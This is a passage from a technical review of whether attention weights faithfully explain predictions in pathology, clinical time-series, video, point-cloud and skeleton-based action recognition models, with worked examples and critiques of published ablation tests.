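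The test shows that highly weighted regions matter, but not that they matter because of their weights. The classifier receives both the original slots and the graph network's output, so removing a region affects both inputs. The test also compared removal by weight only with random removal. Ranking regions by size might have done well too, if the largest region tends to have the highest weight and to be the most damaging to lose. Setting some of the seven slots to zero also creates unusual inputs, although this affects all three removal orders.

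The result did not carry over to other versions of the model. When Behrad and colleagues trained it to predict a single composition score for paintings, the attention weights were almost equal, so they gave no useful ranking. The same happened when they added DINOv2's features and fine-tuned them. The published maps of salient regions come from another version, which includes DINOv2's features without fine-tuning, whereas the deletion test used the model without those features. The maps agree fairly well with where people looked, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

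### Thousands of patches on a pathology slide

Digital pathology models weight thousands of items instead of seven. A scanned tissue slide is usually too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into patches and an encoder turns each patch into a vector. Attention pooling then combines these vectors into one for the whole slide, and a clinician can view the slide coloured by weight. In the simplest designs, the encoder processes each patch separately, so each weight belongs to one piece of tissue, much as in Jain and Wallace's averaging models. If the patches first exchange information through self-attention, each weight applies to a vector that also contains information from other patches.

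A map can mislead even in the simple design. The weights sum to 1 even on a healthy slide, and if the software stretches the colours to fill the scale, some healthy tissue will always look suspicious. As with words, a bright patch may be evidence against the diagnosis.

We would learn almost nothing by removing single patches. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patches contain tumour, share 0.9 of the weight equally and have a value effect of 3, while the rest have a value effect of 0. By the deletion formula given earlier, removing one tumour patch lowers the slide's score of 2.7 by about 0.0005, but removing all 500 lowers it to 0. A useful test would therefore remove growing groups of patches in order of weight and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size. Strange inputs should be less of a problem here than in photographs, because a slide with patches removed resembles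 a smaller tissue sample, and the network already has to handle samples of different sizes.

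## Do temporal attention weights show which moments mattered?

Temporal attention weights can show roughly when a network's evidence occurs, but they are unreliable for identifying the exact frame or reading the network used. The vector at one moment often contains information from other moments, and neighbouring moments can be so alike that the network could just as well have weighted one as another. In a recent test on moving point clouds, attention weights did far worse than methods that alter the input and measure the effect.

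### What one moment's vector contains

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a state forward. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, describe the state of one such forecasting model as a summary of all past observations. Suppose a very simple network updates its state by

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\,x_t$$

and attention puts all its weight on the last state. The heat map would show only the last moment, but that moment supplies just 0.2 of the state. Moments ten or more steps earlier supply $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, and those in between supply the remaining 0.69. A network that also reads the sequence backwards mixes in later moments too.

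Some mixing is unavoidable if the network has to recognise motion, because no single frame contains motion. If a network computed each frame's vector and weight from that frame alone, a clip played backwards would give the same weighted sum, so the network could not tell picking up a cup from putting it down. A network that can tell them apart must have combined frames, or used their order, before computing the sum.

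The weights of single frames can also mislead when many frames are nearly identical. Suppose an action lasts 20 frames, each with a weight of 0.04, and one odd frame outside the action has a weight of 0.1. The odd frame is the darkest on the heat map, although the action as a whole has eight times its weight. Adding up the weights over a stretch of time therefore makes more sense. As with the patches of a pathology slide, removing one frame would hardly change the score, so a test should remove whole stretches. The same applies when the frames contain skeletons instead of photographs.

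### A design that keeps visits apart

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN* to limit the mixing. It predicts a diagnosis, such as heart failure, from a patient's past visits, each recorded as a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Its recurrent networks compute only the weights, and each vector being weighted comes directly from a single visit.

If $x_j$ marks which codes occur in visit $j$, the visit's vector is $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest back to the earliest. One produces an ordinary attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit. The other produces a vector $\beta_j$, with entries between −1 and 1, that scales each component of the visit's vector separately. For a single diagnosis, the score is

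$$s = w \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j \odot v_j) + b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. Because $v_j$ is a plain sum over codes, the score splits exactly into a constant and one contribution for each code $k$ in each visit:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\; w \cdot \big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\; x_{j,k}$$

Suppose a visit has a weight $\alpha_j$ of 0.6 and contains two codes. The part of the formula after $\alpha_j$ is 1.5 for one code and −1.4 for the other, so their contributions are 0.9 and −0.84, and the visit adds only 0.06 in total. A heat map of $\alpha_j$ would show the weight of 0.6 but not that the two codes nearly cancel out.

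Choi and colleagues reported that their model was about as accurate as ordinary recurrent networks on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients, so the more readable design seems to have lost little accuracy.

The contributions still don't show how the prediction would change if a code were missing from the record. In RETAIN, each visit's vector depends only on that visit, but the networks that compute its weights, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, process later visits first. A drug prescribed last month can therefore change how much a diagnosis from three years ago counts, and the formula attributes that change entirely to the old diagnosis.

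### Masking variables in a forecasting model

CVTA goes further and has no recurrent state. It forecasts the next measurement of each variable, for example in intensive care, where readings arrive at irregular times. For each variable it keeps the latest value, the time since that reading, and the slope between the last two readings. One attention step weights the variables' latest values and another weights their slopes. The model adds the two results to the latest value of the variable it is forecasting:

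$$\hat{y} = x + \hat{y}_{\text{recent}} + \hat{y}_{\text{slope}}$$

A weight on sodium therefore applies to sodium's latest reading or slope, so the test below concerns weights over variables rather than moments in a sequence.

Joshi and Hauskrecht used Serrano and Smith's method to set the three largest attention weights to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and measure the change in mean squared error. They then did the same with the three smallest. On Physionet, a dataset with 37 hospital variables, zeroing the top three raised the error by 0.0417 (95% interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), while zeroing the bottom three lowered it by 0.0000112. The model's normal error there is about 0.0023, so zeroing the top three made it nearly 20 times as large.

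The size of the effect depended heavily on what the model was forecasting. The table gives errors in thousandths.

| Forecast variable | No masking | Top three masked | Bottom three masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 1.52 | 199.62 | 1.51 |
| Sodium | 1.02 | 47.92 | 1.02 |
| Heart rate | 1.27 | 3.45 | 1.27 |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 2.48 | 3.55 | 2.48 |
| Troponin I (a sign of heart damage) | 63.79 | 75.94 | 64.02 |

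Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. Their results show that the model depends on the heavily weighted variables, but the comparison is easy to pass. With 37 variables, the three smallest weights are probably close to zero, so removing them would have had little effect. In a published example, the three largest weights add up to about 0.50, so masking them also roughly doubles every other weight. Joshi and Hauskrecht don't report a harder comparison, such as masking three random variables or the top three by some other measure.

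Some of the increase in error may also come from disrupting the model rather than from losing information. If the attention steps added nothing, the model would repeat the latest reading, which should be a fairly good forecast for something as steady as oxygen saturation. An error 131 times the normal one suggests that the unfamiliar weights produced harmful corrections. The test also measures error, whereas faithfulness concerns the prediction itself. If changing the weights moves some forecasts closer to the truth and others further away, the effects on average error can cancel out.

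The measured values also have no effect on the weights. The query depends only on which variable the model is forecasting, and the keys depend only on which variables have readings (or slopes) and how old the readings will be at the time of the forecast. Two patients with the same measurement schedule therefore get identical weights, however ill either is.

In one case study, a patient's lactate rose from 16.96 to 22.42, and the model predicted 21.33. The largest weight, 0.22, was on bicarbonate, which Joshi and Hauskrecht explain by the link between lactate and the blood's acid balance. But the weight would have been the same if both readings had been normal. It may reflect a relationship the model learned across patients, but it can't show why the forecast was high for this one.

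### Before a cell divides or dies

In *Understanding Cell Fate Decisions with Temporal Attention*, Bürger, Dias Gomes and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict whether a cancer cell will divide or die, using microscope recordings with one frame every half hour. An image network turns each frame into a vector, eight layers of self-attention mix these vectors, and a final attention layer provides the weights that the team interprets.

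For cells that divided, the average weight peaked at the last frame. On a scale set by the smallest and largest weights, it was 0.62 one frame earlier and 0.22 at the tenth frame before the event. For cells that died, the average weight peaked at the fifth frame before the event. It was still 0.42 at the 30th frame before the event, but only 0.07 at the 45th.

Bürger and colleagues also tested the model on shortened recordings from cultures treated with a chemotherapy drug. The table shows the share of each kind of cell that the model classified correctly. The figure marked "about" was calculated from the published average for the two kinds.

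| Frames given to the model | Dividing cells | Dying cells |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.963 | 0.955 |
| Only the last 5 | 0.942 | 0.687 |
| Only the last 80 | above 0.96 | 0.946 |
| All but the last 5 | 0.851 | about 0.96 |
| All but the last 50 | 0.342 | 0.893 |

The last five frames were enough to recognise 94% of the dividing cells, whose attention weights were concentrated at the end of the recording. Dying cells had more even weights and needed a longer recording. So the weights seem to reflect a real difference in timing between the two classes.

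The weights are less reliable about which frames the model needed. The model still recognised 84% of dividing cells without the last 25 frames, which had received most of the weight for those cells. The late frames were nearly sufficient but mostly not necessary, and a heat map can't show this difference. The last frame's vector may also contain evidence from hours earlier, because the eight earlier layers mix information across frames.

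The figures for single classes also need careful interpretation. Without the last 50 frames, the model classified 89% of the dying cells as dying, but it also classified 66% of the dividing cells as dying. It may simply predict death when it detects no sign of division, in which case the stable figure for dying cells isn't evidence of an early signal. Baer and colleagues found similar differences between classes when they perturbed time series. In the test's favour, the model had been trained on recordings with a random 10% to 50% hidden at the end, though training did not hide beginnings in the same way.

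Bürger and colleagues then used the weights to look for biological causes. In the 10% of frames with the largest weights, cells were larger than in the other frames and had a stronger signal from p53, a protein involved in the response to DNA damage. For dividing cells, though, the highest-weighted frames are mostly the latest ones. Anything that changes steadily before division, such as cell size, will differ between late and early frames whether or not the model uses it. Comparing frames from the same stage, or removing the p53 channel from the images, would be a better test.

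### Inverted weights in video

Mitsuhara, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) ran an early quantitative test for video in *ST-ABN*. Their network computes a spatial map for each frame and one number for each moment. These numbers are sigmoid gates between 0 and 1 that don't have to sum to 1, so they are not attention weights in the sense used here. To test them, the team replaced each gate $M$ with $1 - M$ and ran the trained network again on two datasets with 174 everyday actions.

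| Gates inverted | Accuracy, first dataset | Accuracy, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 64.1% |
| Spatial | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Temporal | 20.0% | 43.1% |
| Both | 6.9% | 14.2% |

Mitsuhara and colleagues take the drops as evidence that the gates mark the regions and moments that matter. The network does depend on its gates, but inversion also changes their overall size. If every moment had a gate of 0.9, the gates wouldn't show which moments mattered, but inverting them to 0.1 would shrink the gated features to a ninth of their size and probably reduce accuracy. Shuffling the gates among the frames would have kept their sizes and tested only their positions. Inverting softmax weights this way wouldn't be useful either, since the inverted weights for 32 frames would sum to 31 instead of 1.

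### Moving point clouds

A more recent paper, *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (Wang, 2026), compared attention with other methods on P4Transformer, a model that classifies actions such as waving or kicking in point-cloud video. In this kind of video, a depth sensor records each frame as a set of points in space. Raw attention is the weight that each token receives in the last layer, and each token covers a small region over a short stretch of time.

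Wang ran the deletion and insertion tests on 287 clips, removing or adding points instead of pixels. The table shows some of the areas under the curves.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| Attention rollout | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.601 | 0.766 |
| Raw attention | 0.542 | 0.688 |
| Amount of motion, ignoring the model | 0.505 | 0.860 |
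| Integrated gradients | 0.282 | 0.862 |
| Removing one region at a time | 0.233 | 0.784 |
| Wang's own method | 0.179 | 0.761 |

Raw attention did much better on deletion than a random order, and better than the two methods that combine attention across layers. But ranking points by how much they moved, without using the model, did about as well. So a user who sees the attention map highlight the waving arm learns little about this particular network.

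The random order scored 0.920 on insertion, higher than every other ranking in the table, which suggests a problem with the test itself. Wang explains that a random selection of points preserves the shape of the whole body, so the model can recognise the action from a scattered fraction of them. The insertion test therefore rewards scattered rankings, and Wang relies mainly on deletion.

The same reasoning suggests that the deletion test favours rankings that group neighbouring points, since removing a whole arm does more damage than thinning out the body. Wang's method gives all the points in a region the same score, so the test removes them together. Averaging the attention weights over the same regions first would have made the comparison fairer. But grouping can't explain the whole gap. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, score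 each point separately and still reached 0.282.

Wang also shows how redundancy can hide an important body part. With 24 regions instead of 12, an arm is more likely to span several regions, so removing any one of them leaves enough of the arm to support the prediction. The deletion score from changing one region at a time rose from 0.272 to 0.334 on a 40-clip subset. When Wang instead altered random combinations of regions and estimated each region's average effect, the score stayed at about 0.21.

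### One map for motion and appearance

Even a faithful ranking of places and moments doesn't show why each one mattered. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot that recognises the action "put down plate". Its classifier might rely on the plate's appearance or on the downward movement. A single map is bright in both cases, but a classifier that relies on appearance would fail when a hand covers the plate, and one that relies on movement would fail when someone lowers a different object.

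Separating the map into space and time doesn't solve this. *STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024) proposes reading both spatial and temporal importance from a video transformer's attention values, which takes about 0.16 seconds per clip where older methods take minutes. But suppose half of the weight is on the left early in the clip and half is on the right later. The spatial map shows left and right as equally bright, and the temporal map does the same for early and late. Attention that followed an object moving from right to left would produce the same two maps. Only the full grid of places and moments can distinguish the two cases, and it still won't show whether the model used the movement or the object.

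Wang's method separates the two by changing the input. For each region, it freezes the motion, replaces the shape with a single moving point, or does both. If $\varphi$ is the model's score for its predicted class, the motion's share of the region's effect is

$$S_{\text{mot}} = \tfrac12\big[(\varphi - \varphi_{\text{frozen}}) + (\varphi_{\text{no shape}} - \varphi_{\text{neither}})\big]$$

and the shape's share follows by swapping the two middle terms. With scores of 5 for the original, 2 for the frozen version, 3 without shape and 1 with neither, motion accounts for 2.5 and shape for 1.5. Together they make up the whole drop of 4.

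To check this, Wang trained models on two tasks, one where the classes differed only in the speed of one arm and one where they differed only in its thickness. On P4Transformer, motion made up 83% of the arm's importance in the speed task and 60% in the thickness task. Motion's share was higher in the speed task, as it should be, but 60% is high for a task where only thickness distinguishes the classes. Training was also unreliable, with only three of six runs on the speed task doing better than chance.

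Vasu and colleagues use two masks instead, one over pixels and one over frames. The first blurs pixels, while the second replaces each discarded frame with a copy of the nearest kept one, which stops the motion without blanking the picture. They search for small masks that preserve the prediction. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of kitchen videos, their pixel mask had a deletion area of 0.10 with one of the two classifiers they tested, compared with 0.22 for a single mask trained in the same way. Part of this gap may come from the test, which could favor methods with two masks because it keeps the discarded frames frozen while it deletes pixels.

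The frame mask can reveal shortcuts. For clips that the classifier labelled "wash", the mask kept an average of only 0.8 of 8 frames, yet the classifier remained about 90% confident. The classifier may therefore recognise washing from the scene rather than the movement. Temporal attention weights couldn't have shown this possibility so directly, because they sum to 1 even when no moment is special.

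The masks don't completely separate the evidence for the object from the evidence for the action. During the search, the object's score should guide the pixel mask and the action's score should guide the frame mask, but the object's score affected the frame mask slightly more than the action's score did. Vasu and colleagues also discount insertion scores, in their case because larger masks tend to get higher ones. Neither their method nor Wang's leads on insertion, so Vasu and Wang both have an interest in dismissing it, but Wang's result for a random order is a good reason to do so.

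### Heads that work together

In a video transformer, information can also travel across a clip over several layers, so no single attention map shows the whole path. If a head in each layer attends only to the neighbouring moment, a change in the first moment can reach the second after one layer, the third after two, and so on. Each of these heads' maps would show only short-range attention, even though the first moment affects distant ones.

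Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, found this pattern in V-JEPA, a video transformer with 384 heads. They kept either the half of the heads that attend to the nearest places or the half that attend to the most distant ones, and slightly changed one token in the middle of the input. Tokens at the edge of the picture responded more strongly with the long-range heads in the early layers, but more strongly with the short-range heads in the later layers. The effects of the short-range heads also spread to other moments. A spatial map drawn from the short-range heads would therefore miss their effects on distant parts of the picture and on other moments.

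Ranking the heads individually also missed their joint effect. Yang and colleagues scored each head by the average loss of accuracy over many random ablations that included it. Switching off the top quarter by this score lowered accuracy by 34.3 percentage points on a ten-action task, while switching off the quarter with the shortest spatial range lowered it by 43.6. They retrained a simple classifier after each ablation, so these losses measure how much useful information the model's representation lost, not how the original classifier would have performed.

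They then replaced the attention weights of the switched-off heads with fixed averages that depended only on the distance between tokens in space and time. This recovered 56% of the loss for the heads with short spatial range and 75% for those with the shortest temporal range. The fixed weights are the same for every video, so much of what these heads do doesn't depend on which moments matter in a particular clip. A map of their weights would mostly show a general pattern of combining neighbouring moments.

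## What do attention weights show in skeleton-based action recognition?

Attention maps in skeleton-based action recognition tend to highlight the joints and moments that people expect, such as the foot in a kick. Published studies show that attention can make these networks more accurate, but they rarely test whether the highlighted joints and moments determined the prediction. Frame weights need especially careful interpretation because they can rise over a clip simply as the network accumulates information.

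### Twenty-five named joints

A skeleton recording consists of the positions of a person's body joints in each frame. All the studies below use NTU RGB+D, a dataset of 56,880 clips of 40 people performing 60 actions, such as drinking, writing or kicking another person, in front of three Kinect depth cameras. Each person has 25 joints with three coordinates each, so each frame has 75 numbers per person. The network predicts the action from the sequence of these numbers. The cross-subject test uses clips of people who aren't in the training data, and the cross-view test uses clips from a camera angle that isn't in the training data.

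Skeleton data is better suited than most data to testing whether attention weights explain predictions faithfully. Researchers rank 25 joints instead of hundreds of words or image patches, and each joint has the same label in every clip. They can therefore average the weight on the left hand over thousands of clips, or specify before an experiment which joints should matter for recognizing drinking. The recording also has no background, so a network can't infer the action from surroundings such as a basketball court.

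Joints are not independent, however. The wrist is always one forearm's length from the elbow, so a network without the wrist data can still infer much of the movement from the elbow. And because hands and feet do most of the moving, an attention map that always highlighted them would look sensible for most actions, whichever joints the network relied on.

### Joint weights that scale coordinates

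Song, Lan and colleagues (2016), in *An End-to-End Spatio-Temporal Attention Model for Human Action Recognition from Skeleton Data*, built an early model of this kind from LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory that learned gates control. A main network classifies the action, and two smaller ones compute weights for joints and for frames. In frame $t$, the scores for the $K$ joints depend on all the current positions $x_t$ and on a state $h^s_{t-1}$ that summarises earlier frames:

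$$s_t = U_s\tanh(W_{xs}x_t + W_{hs}h^s_{t-1} + b_s) + b_{us}, \qquad \alpha_{t,k} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,k})}{\sum_i \exp(s_{t,i})}, \qquad x'_{t,k} = \alpha_{t,k}\,x_{t,k}$$

The $\alpha_{t,k}$ sum to 1 in each frame, but the model passes the scaled joint positions on separately instead of adding them together. The main network has its own parameters for each joint, and these can compensate for a small weight. A joint with a weight of 0.02 and a parameter of 10 has the same effect as one with a weight of 0.2 and a parameter of 1. Comparing the weights of two joints in the same frame is therefore risky. Comparing one joint's weight across frames is safer, since the same parameters apply each time.

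Scaling also moves a joint towards the origin of the coordinate system. If preprocessing puts the middle of the spine at the origin in every frame, that joint's coordinates are always zero, so its weight has no direct effect, however large.

A weight can even carry information about other joints. Suppose a foot stays still, 1 metre from the origin, and its weight rises from 0.02 to 0.10 because a hand goes up. Because the weight scales the foot's position, the foot appears to the main network to move from 0.02 to 0.10 metres from the origin. The network could use this as a signal about the hand, but a map of the weights would highlight the foot.

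Without an extra penalty, Song and colleagues found that the attention network tended to ignore many joints throughout a clip, even joints that were useful for recognising the action. They added a term that depends on each joint's average weight over the clip, $\bar\alpha_k$. Because these averages sum to 1, the term simplifies:

$$\lambda_1\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-\bar\alpha_k)^2 = \lambda_1\Big(K - 2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar\alpha_k^2\Big)$$

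The penalty is smallest when all the averages are equal. With 25 joints and the $\lambda_1$ of 0.01 that the team used on NTU RGB+D, moving all the weight from an equal spread to a single joint adds less than 0.01 to the loss. The penalty therefore favours equal averages only weakly, and it still lets the weights vary between frames. The observation behind the penalty matters more to a reader of these maps, because it means a low weight doesn't show that a joint lacks information about the action. The map might still be faithful if the network ignored the joint.

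For a clip of one person kicking another, the largest attention weights fell on the kicker's left foot, right elbow and left hand, and on the other person's torso and right foot. Song and colleagues call this pattern consistent with human perception, so it is evidence of the weights' plausibility.

### Frame weights that rise over time

The second attention network gives each frame a weight $\beta_t$, and the final class scores $o$ are a weighted sum of the main network's outputs $z_t$:

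$$\beta_t = \text{ReLU}(w_x x_t + w_h h_{t-1} + b), \qquad o = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_t z_t$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero but sets no upper limit, so the frame weights are gates rather than attention weights in the strict sense. If all of them double, every class score also doubles, and the network predicts the same class with higher confidence.

This part of the model does form a weighted sum, so frame $t$ contributes exactly $\beta_t z_{t,i}$ to the score of class $i$. But $z_t$ comes from a recurrent network that has already processed every frame up to $t$. The invented example below shows why that matters. Its output column gives the score for "kicking" minus the score for "punching".

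| Frame | What happens | Weight | Output | Contribution | Rise in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Standing | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Foot at its highest | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Foot coming down | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Standing | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

The last two frames appear to matter most, judging by either their weights or their contributions. But frame 5 shows a person standing still, and its output is high only because the network's memory still holds the kick. If frame 3 contains all the evidence for kicking, changing that one frame could remove the whole lead of 3.9.

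Song and colleagues noticed this problem. They write that the weight usually increases because the LSTM accumulates information, so they also plot the difference between neighbouring frames, $\Delta\beta_t = \beta_t - \beta_{t-1}$, and treat this difference as the importance of frame $t$. In their kicking clip, the difference peaked as the foot reached its highest point.

The differences probably give a better idea of when something happened, but they are not a measure of importance either. With $\beta_0 = 0$, the class scores can be rewritten as

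$$o = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta\beta_t \sum_{s=t}^{T} z_s$$

so a rise at frame $t$ multiplies the total output from that frame to the end of the clip. In the example, the rise of 0.4 at frame 3 multiplies 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and accounts for 2.0 of the 3.9. By the same accounting, frame 1 supplies 1.0, although nothing had happened yet. And if the weight had levelled off before the kick, the difference at the kick would be close to zero. A rise marks the start of a stretch that the network counts more heavily. To learn what one frame did, a researcher has to change that frame's coordinates and run the rest of the clip again.

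### Accuracy with and without attention

Papers on skeleton-based action recognition usually support their attention modules with ablations that compare the whole network with and without the module. Song and colleagues report gains of up to 5.1 percentage points from joint weights and up to 6.4 from frame weights.

The gains were mostly smaller in a more accurate model three years later. In *Learning Coupled Spatial-Temporal Attention for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, Wang (2019) computed one weight $s_i$ for each joint from its path through the whole clip and one weight $t_j$ for each frame, then multiplied every coordinate by $t_j s_i$. With 30 frames and 25 joints, the resulting map has 750 cells, but only 55 numbers determine it. The ratio between a hand's weight and a foot's is therefore the same in every frame. If two people walk up to each other and shake hands, the map can't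 show that the legs mattered first and the hands later.

The table gives accuracy in percent. UESTC is another dataset, with 25,600 clips of 40 actions.

| Version | UESTC, cross-subject | UESTC, cross-view | NTU, cross-subject | NTU, cross-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attentions | 95.6 | 81.1 | 84.9 | 89.9 |
| No joint weights | 95.4 | 79.9 | 84.3 | 88.8 |
| No frame weights | 95.2 | 80.1 | 84.2 | 89.1 |
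| Neither | 95.1 | 78.4 | 84.4 | 88.9 |

Removing both kinds of attention lowered accuracy by 0.5 and 2.7 points on UESTC and by 0.5 and 1.0 points on NTU RGB+D. In three of the eight comparisons, all on NTU RGB+D, removing one kind lowered accuracy more than removing both. Wang suggests that a model with only one kind of weight wrongly treats that weight as constant across the other dimension. But the full model has the same restriction, since its joint weights keep the same proportions in every frame. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the differences are only 0.1 or 0.2 points, or about 17 to 33 of the 16,560 clips in the cross-subject test, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

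An average gain can also hide large differences between actions. *Skeleton Based Human Action Recognition with Global Context-Aware Attention LSTM Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives every joint in every frame a weight, using one softmax over the whole clip. The network computes the weights from a summary of the whole clip, updates the summary with the result, and repeats both steps once. The paper reports accuracy, in percent, for the three actions whose attention maps it shows.

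| Action | No attention | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a selfie | 67.7 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Pointing at something | 71.7 | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| Kicking another person | 81.5 | 83.4 | 86.6 |

The full gains are 0.2, 1.9 and 5.1 points. The test sets have about 300 clips per action, so a gain of 0.2 points is less than one clip. Liu and colleagues say that the maps of all three actions focus better on the informative joints in the second round. The map for selfies therefore became more convincing while recognition of selfies hardly changed.

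Liu and colleagues' maps have two further problems as explanations. First, the initial summary reaches the classifier through the updates, so a joint with almost no weight can still affect the prediction in a way the map doesn't show. Second, they computed the displayed weights with soft attention, whereas their network uses its weights as gates inside the LSTM, so the maps may not show the weights of the network whose accuracy they report. In their tests, the soft version was about one point less accurate.

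Even a 5-point gain from attention would not settle whether the weights faithfully explain the predictions. Kinect often misplaces joints, and attention might help mainly by shrinking the noisiest coordinates. The main network could then rely on some of the remaining joints more than others in ways that the weights don't reflect.

### Learned edges and body parts

By the early 2020s, graph convolutional networks had become the usual choice for skeletons. They treat joints as nodes and bones as edges, and each joint collects features from its neighbours. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stronger, Faster and More Explainable*, write one such step as

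$$f_{out} = \sum_{d=0}^{D} W_d\, f_{in}\,\big(\tilde{A}_d \otimes M_d\big)$$

where $\tilde{A}_d$ records which joints are $d$ bones apart, $\otimes$ multiplies entry by entry, and $M_d$ holds a learned importance for each edge. A drawing of $M_d$ resembles an attention map, but $M_d$ is a parameter with the same value for every clip. It can't explain why the network labelled one clip "throwing" and another "drinking". Nothing in the formula keeps the values positive or makes them sum to 1, and the matrix $W_d$ can make up for a small one.

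Song, Zhang and colleagues also added part attention, which does depend on the clip. It divides the joints into five body parts, averages their features over time, and uses a softmax to weight the parts against one another:

$$f_p = f_{in}(p) \otimes \text{softmax}\big(\text{ReLU}(\text{pool}(f_{in})\,W)\,W_p\big)$$

The softmax runs separately for each feature channel. With 256 channels, one block produces 1,280 weights, so there is no single weight for the left arm. If the arm has a weight of 0.9 in one channel and 0.1 in another, the average of 0.5 matches neither weight, and the classifier may use only one of the two channels. Because of the averaging over time, the weights also can't show when an arm mattered.

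Song, Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of attention in the same network. The table shows cross-subject accuracy, in percent, on NTU RGB+D and on its later extension to 120 actions.

| Attention | Parameters (millions) | 60 actions | 120 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| Frames | 0.77 | 88.6 | 84.8 |
| Joints | 0.77 | 89.1 | 85.3 |
| Body parts | 1.14 | 90.3 | 86.6 |

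Joint attention didn't improve accuracy on the 60-action task but raised it by 1.3 points on the 120-action task, so its usefulness depends on the task even when the architecture stays the same. Frame attention slightly lowered accuracy on the 60-action task. Part attention did best on both tasks, although it used almost 50% more parameters. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because a deeper network with 1.01 million parameters and no attention reached only 88.7% with 60 actions and 84.2% with 120.

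The title's claim of "more explainable" rests on class activation maps for two actions, throwing and drinking. With part attention, the activity was concentrated in the left arm. Without it, the activity was spread across the upper body. The maps don't show the part attention weights. They multiply the features of the last layer by the classifier's weights for the chosen class, so they take the classifier into account, which attention weights do not. But a more concentrated map isn't necessarily more accurate. If the network without part attention used the whole upper body, its diffuse map was correct.

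### Weakening joints in order of importance

Other researchers have tested whether changing the joints that an explanation ranks highest harms the model's predictions the most. None of the studies below ranks joints by attention weights, but they show the problems that a similar test of attention would have to address.

In *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2025) ranked joints by SHAP, which estimates an input's average effect on the output when it is added to different subsets of the other inputs. They changed the network's learned edge importance rather than removing joints from the recording, because setting a joint's coordinates to zero would move it to the origin and distort the skeleton.

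This avoids invalid poses, but it doesn't fully remove a joint. In their version, only the entries $e_i$ that link each joint to itself are adjustable. If one leaves out normalisation and the other learned parameters, a joint's new vector is

$$x_i' = e_i\,x_i + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{neighbours of } i} x_j$$

When $e_i$ is close to zero for the hand, the hand's vector no longer includes the hand's features, but the elbow's vector still includes them. The network also runs with parameters that training never produced, which could disrupt it as much as an unfamiliar pose would.

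The table shows accuracy on three actions after changes to one, five or ten joints. The team rescaled the entries for this dataset because values near zero disrupted the network too much.

| Action (accuracy before) | Joints changed | Highest SHAP | Lowest SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up (0.971) | 1 | 0.883 | 0.940 | 0.956 |
| | 5 | 0.560 | 0.807 | 0.744 |
| | 10 | 0.544 | 0.734 | 0.294 |
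| Putting on a shoe (0.845) | 1 | 0.533 | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| | 5 | 0.400 | 0.575 | 0.568 |
| | 10 | 0.416 | 0.502 | 0.283 |
| Reading (0.797) | 1 | 0.597 | 0.733 | 0.778 |
| | 5 | 0.371 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| | 10 | 0.086 | 0.314 | 0.089 |

For one to five joints, the SHAP ranking did clearly better than a random one. With ten joints, random changes did far more damage than ranked ones in two of the three actions. Tempel and colleagues understate this reversal when they write that random changes lowered accuracy almost as much as ranked ones. If each joint had its own separate effect, changing random sets should have done less damage than changing the highest-ranked joints and more than changing the lowest-ranked. It did more damage than either, so the effect must depend on which joints change together. A test with only one number of joints could have favored either the SHAP ranking or the random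 one, depending on the number chosen.

They also tested a network that screens infants for cerebral palsy from 29 body points. Sensitivity, the share of affected cases that the network detects, was 0.944. Weakening the ten most important points reduced it to 0.372, compared with 0.612 for ten random points. But weakening even one random point reduced it to 0.728, so much of the drop came from disturbing the network at all. The ranking had a much smaller advantage over random choice for predictions that an infant is unaffected. Weakening the ten points most important for that prediction lowered specificity, the share of unaffected cases that the network classifies correctly, from 0.873 to 0.753, and weakening random points lowered it to 0.804. As with the discharge summaries of diabetes patients, the explanation seems more informative when the model finds a disorder than when it doesn't.

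Two different rankings of the joints can both pass the test. *Choose Your Explanation*, a companion study by Tempel, Groos and colleagues (2024), compared SHAP with the gradient-based method Grad-CAM. For one clip of someone picking something up, SHAP emphasised the head and shoulders, while Grad-CAM emphasised the left limbs. The two methods also ordered the joints differently over many clips, yet the team reports that both beat random changes. Beating random changes is evidently too easy a test to identify the better explanation. The team also concedes that its method may favour Grad-CAM.

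In the network for cerebral palsy, they computed Grad-CAM after a convolutional layer and again after a later layer with frame attention. The first ranking of joints worked well, but the second gave erratic results, and the correlation between the two was −0.13. Frame attention highlights all the joints of an important moment together, which blurs the differences between them. In the network for NTU RGB+D, which has joint attention at that point, the correlation was only 0.24. A map of joints taken after an attention layer may therefore depend as much on the type of attention as on the joints the network used.

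### Moving joints within sensor error

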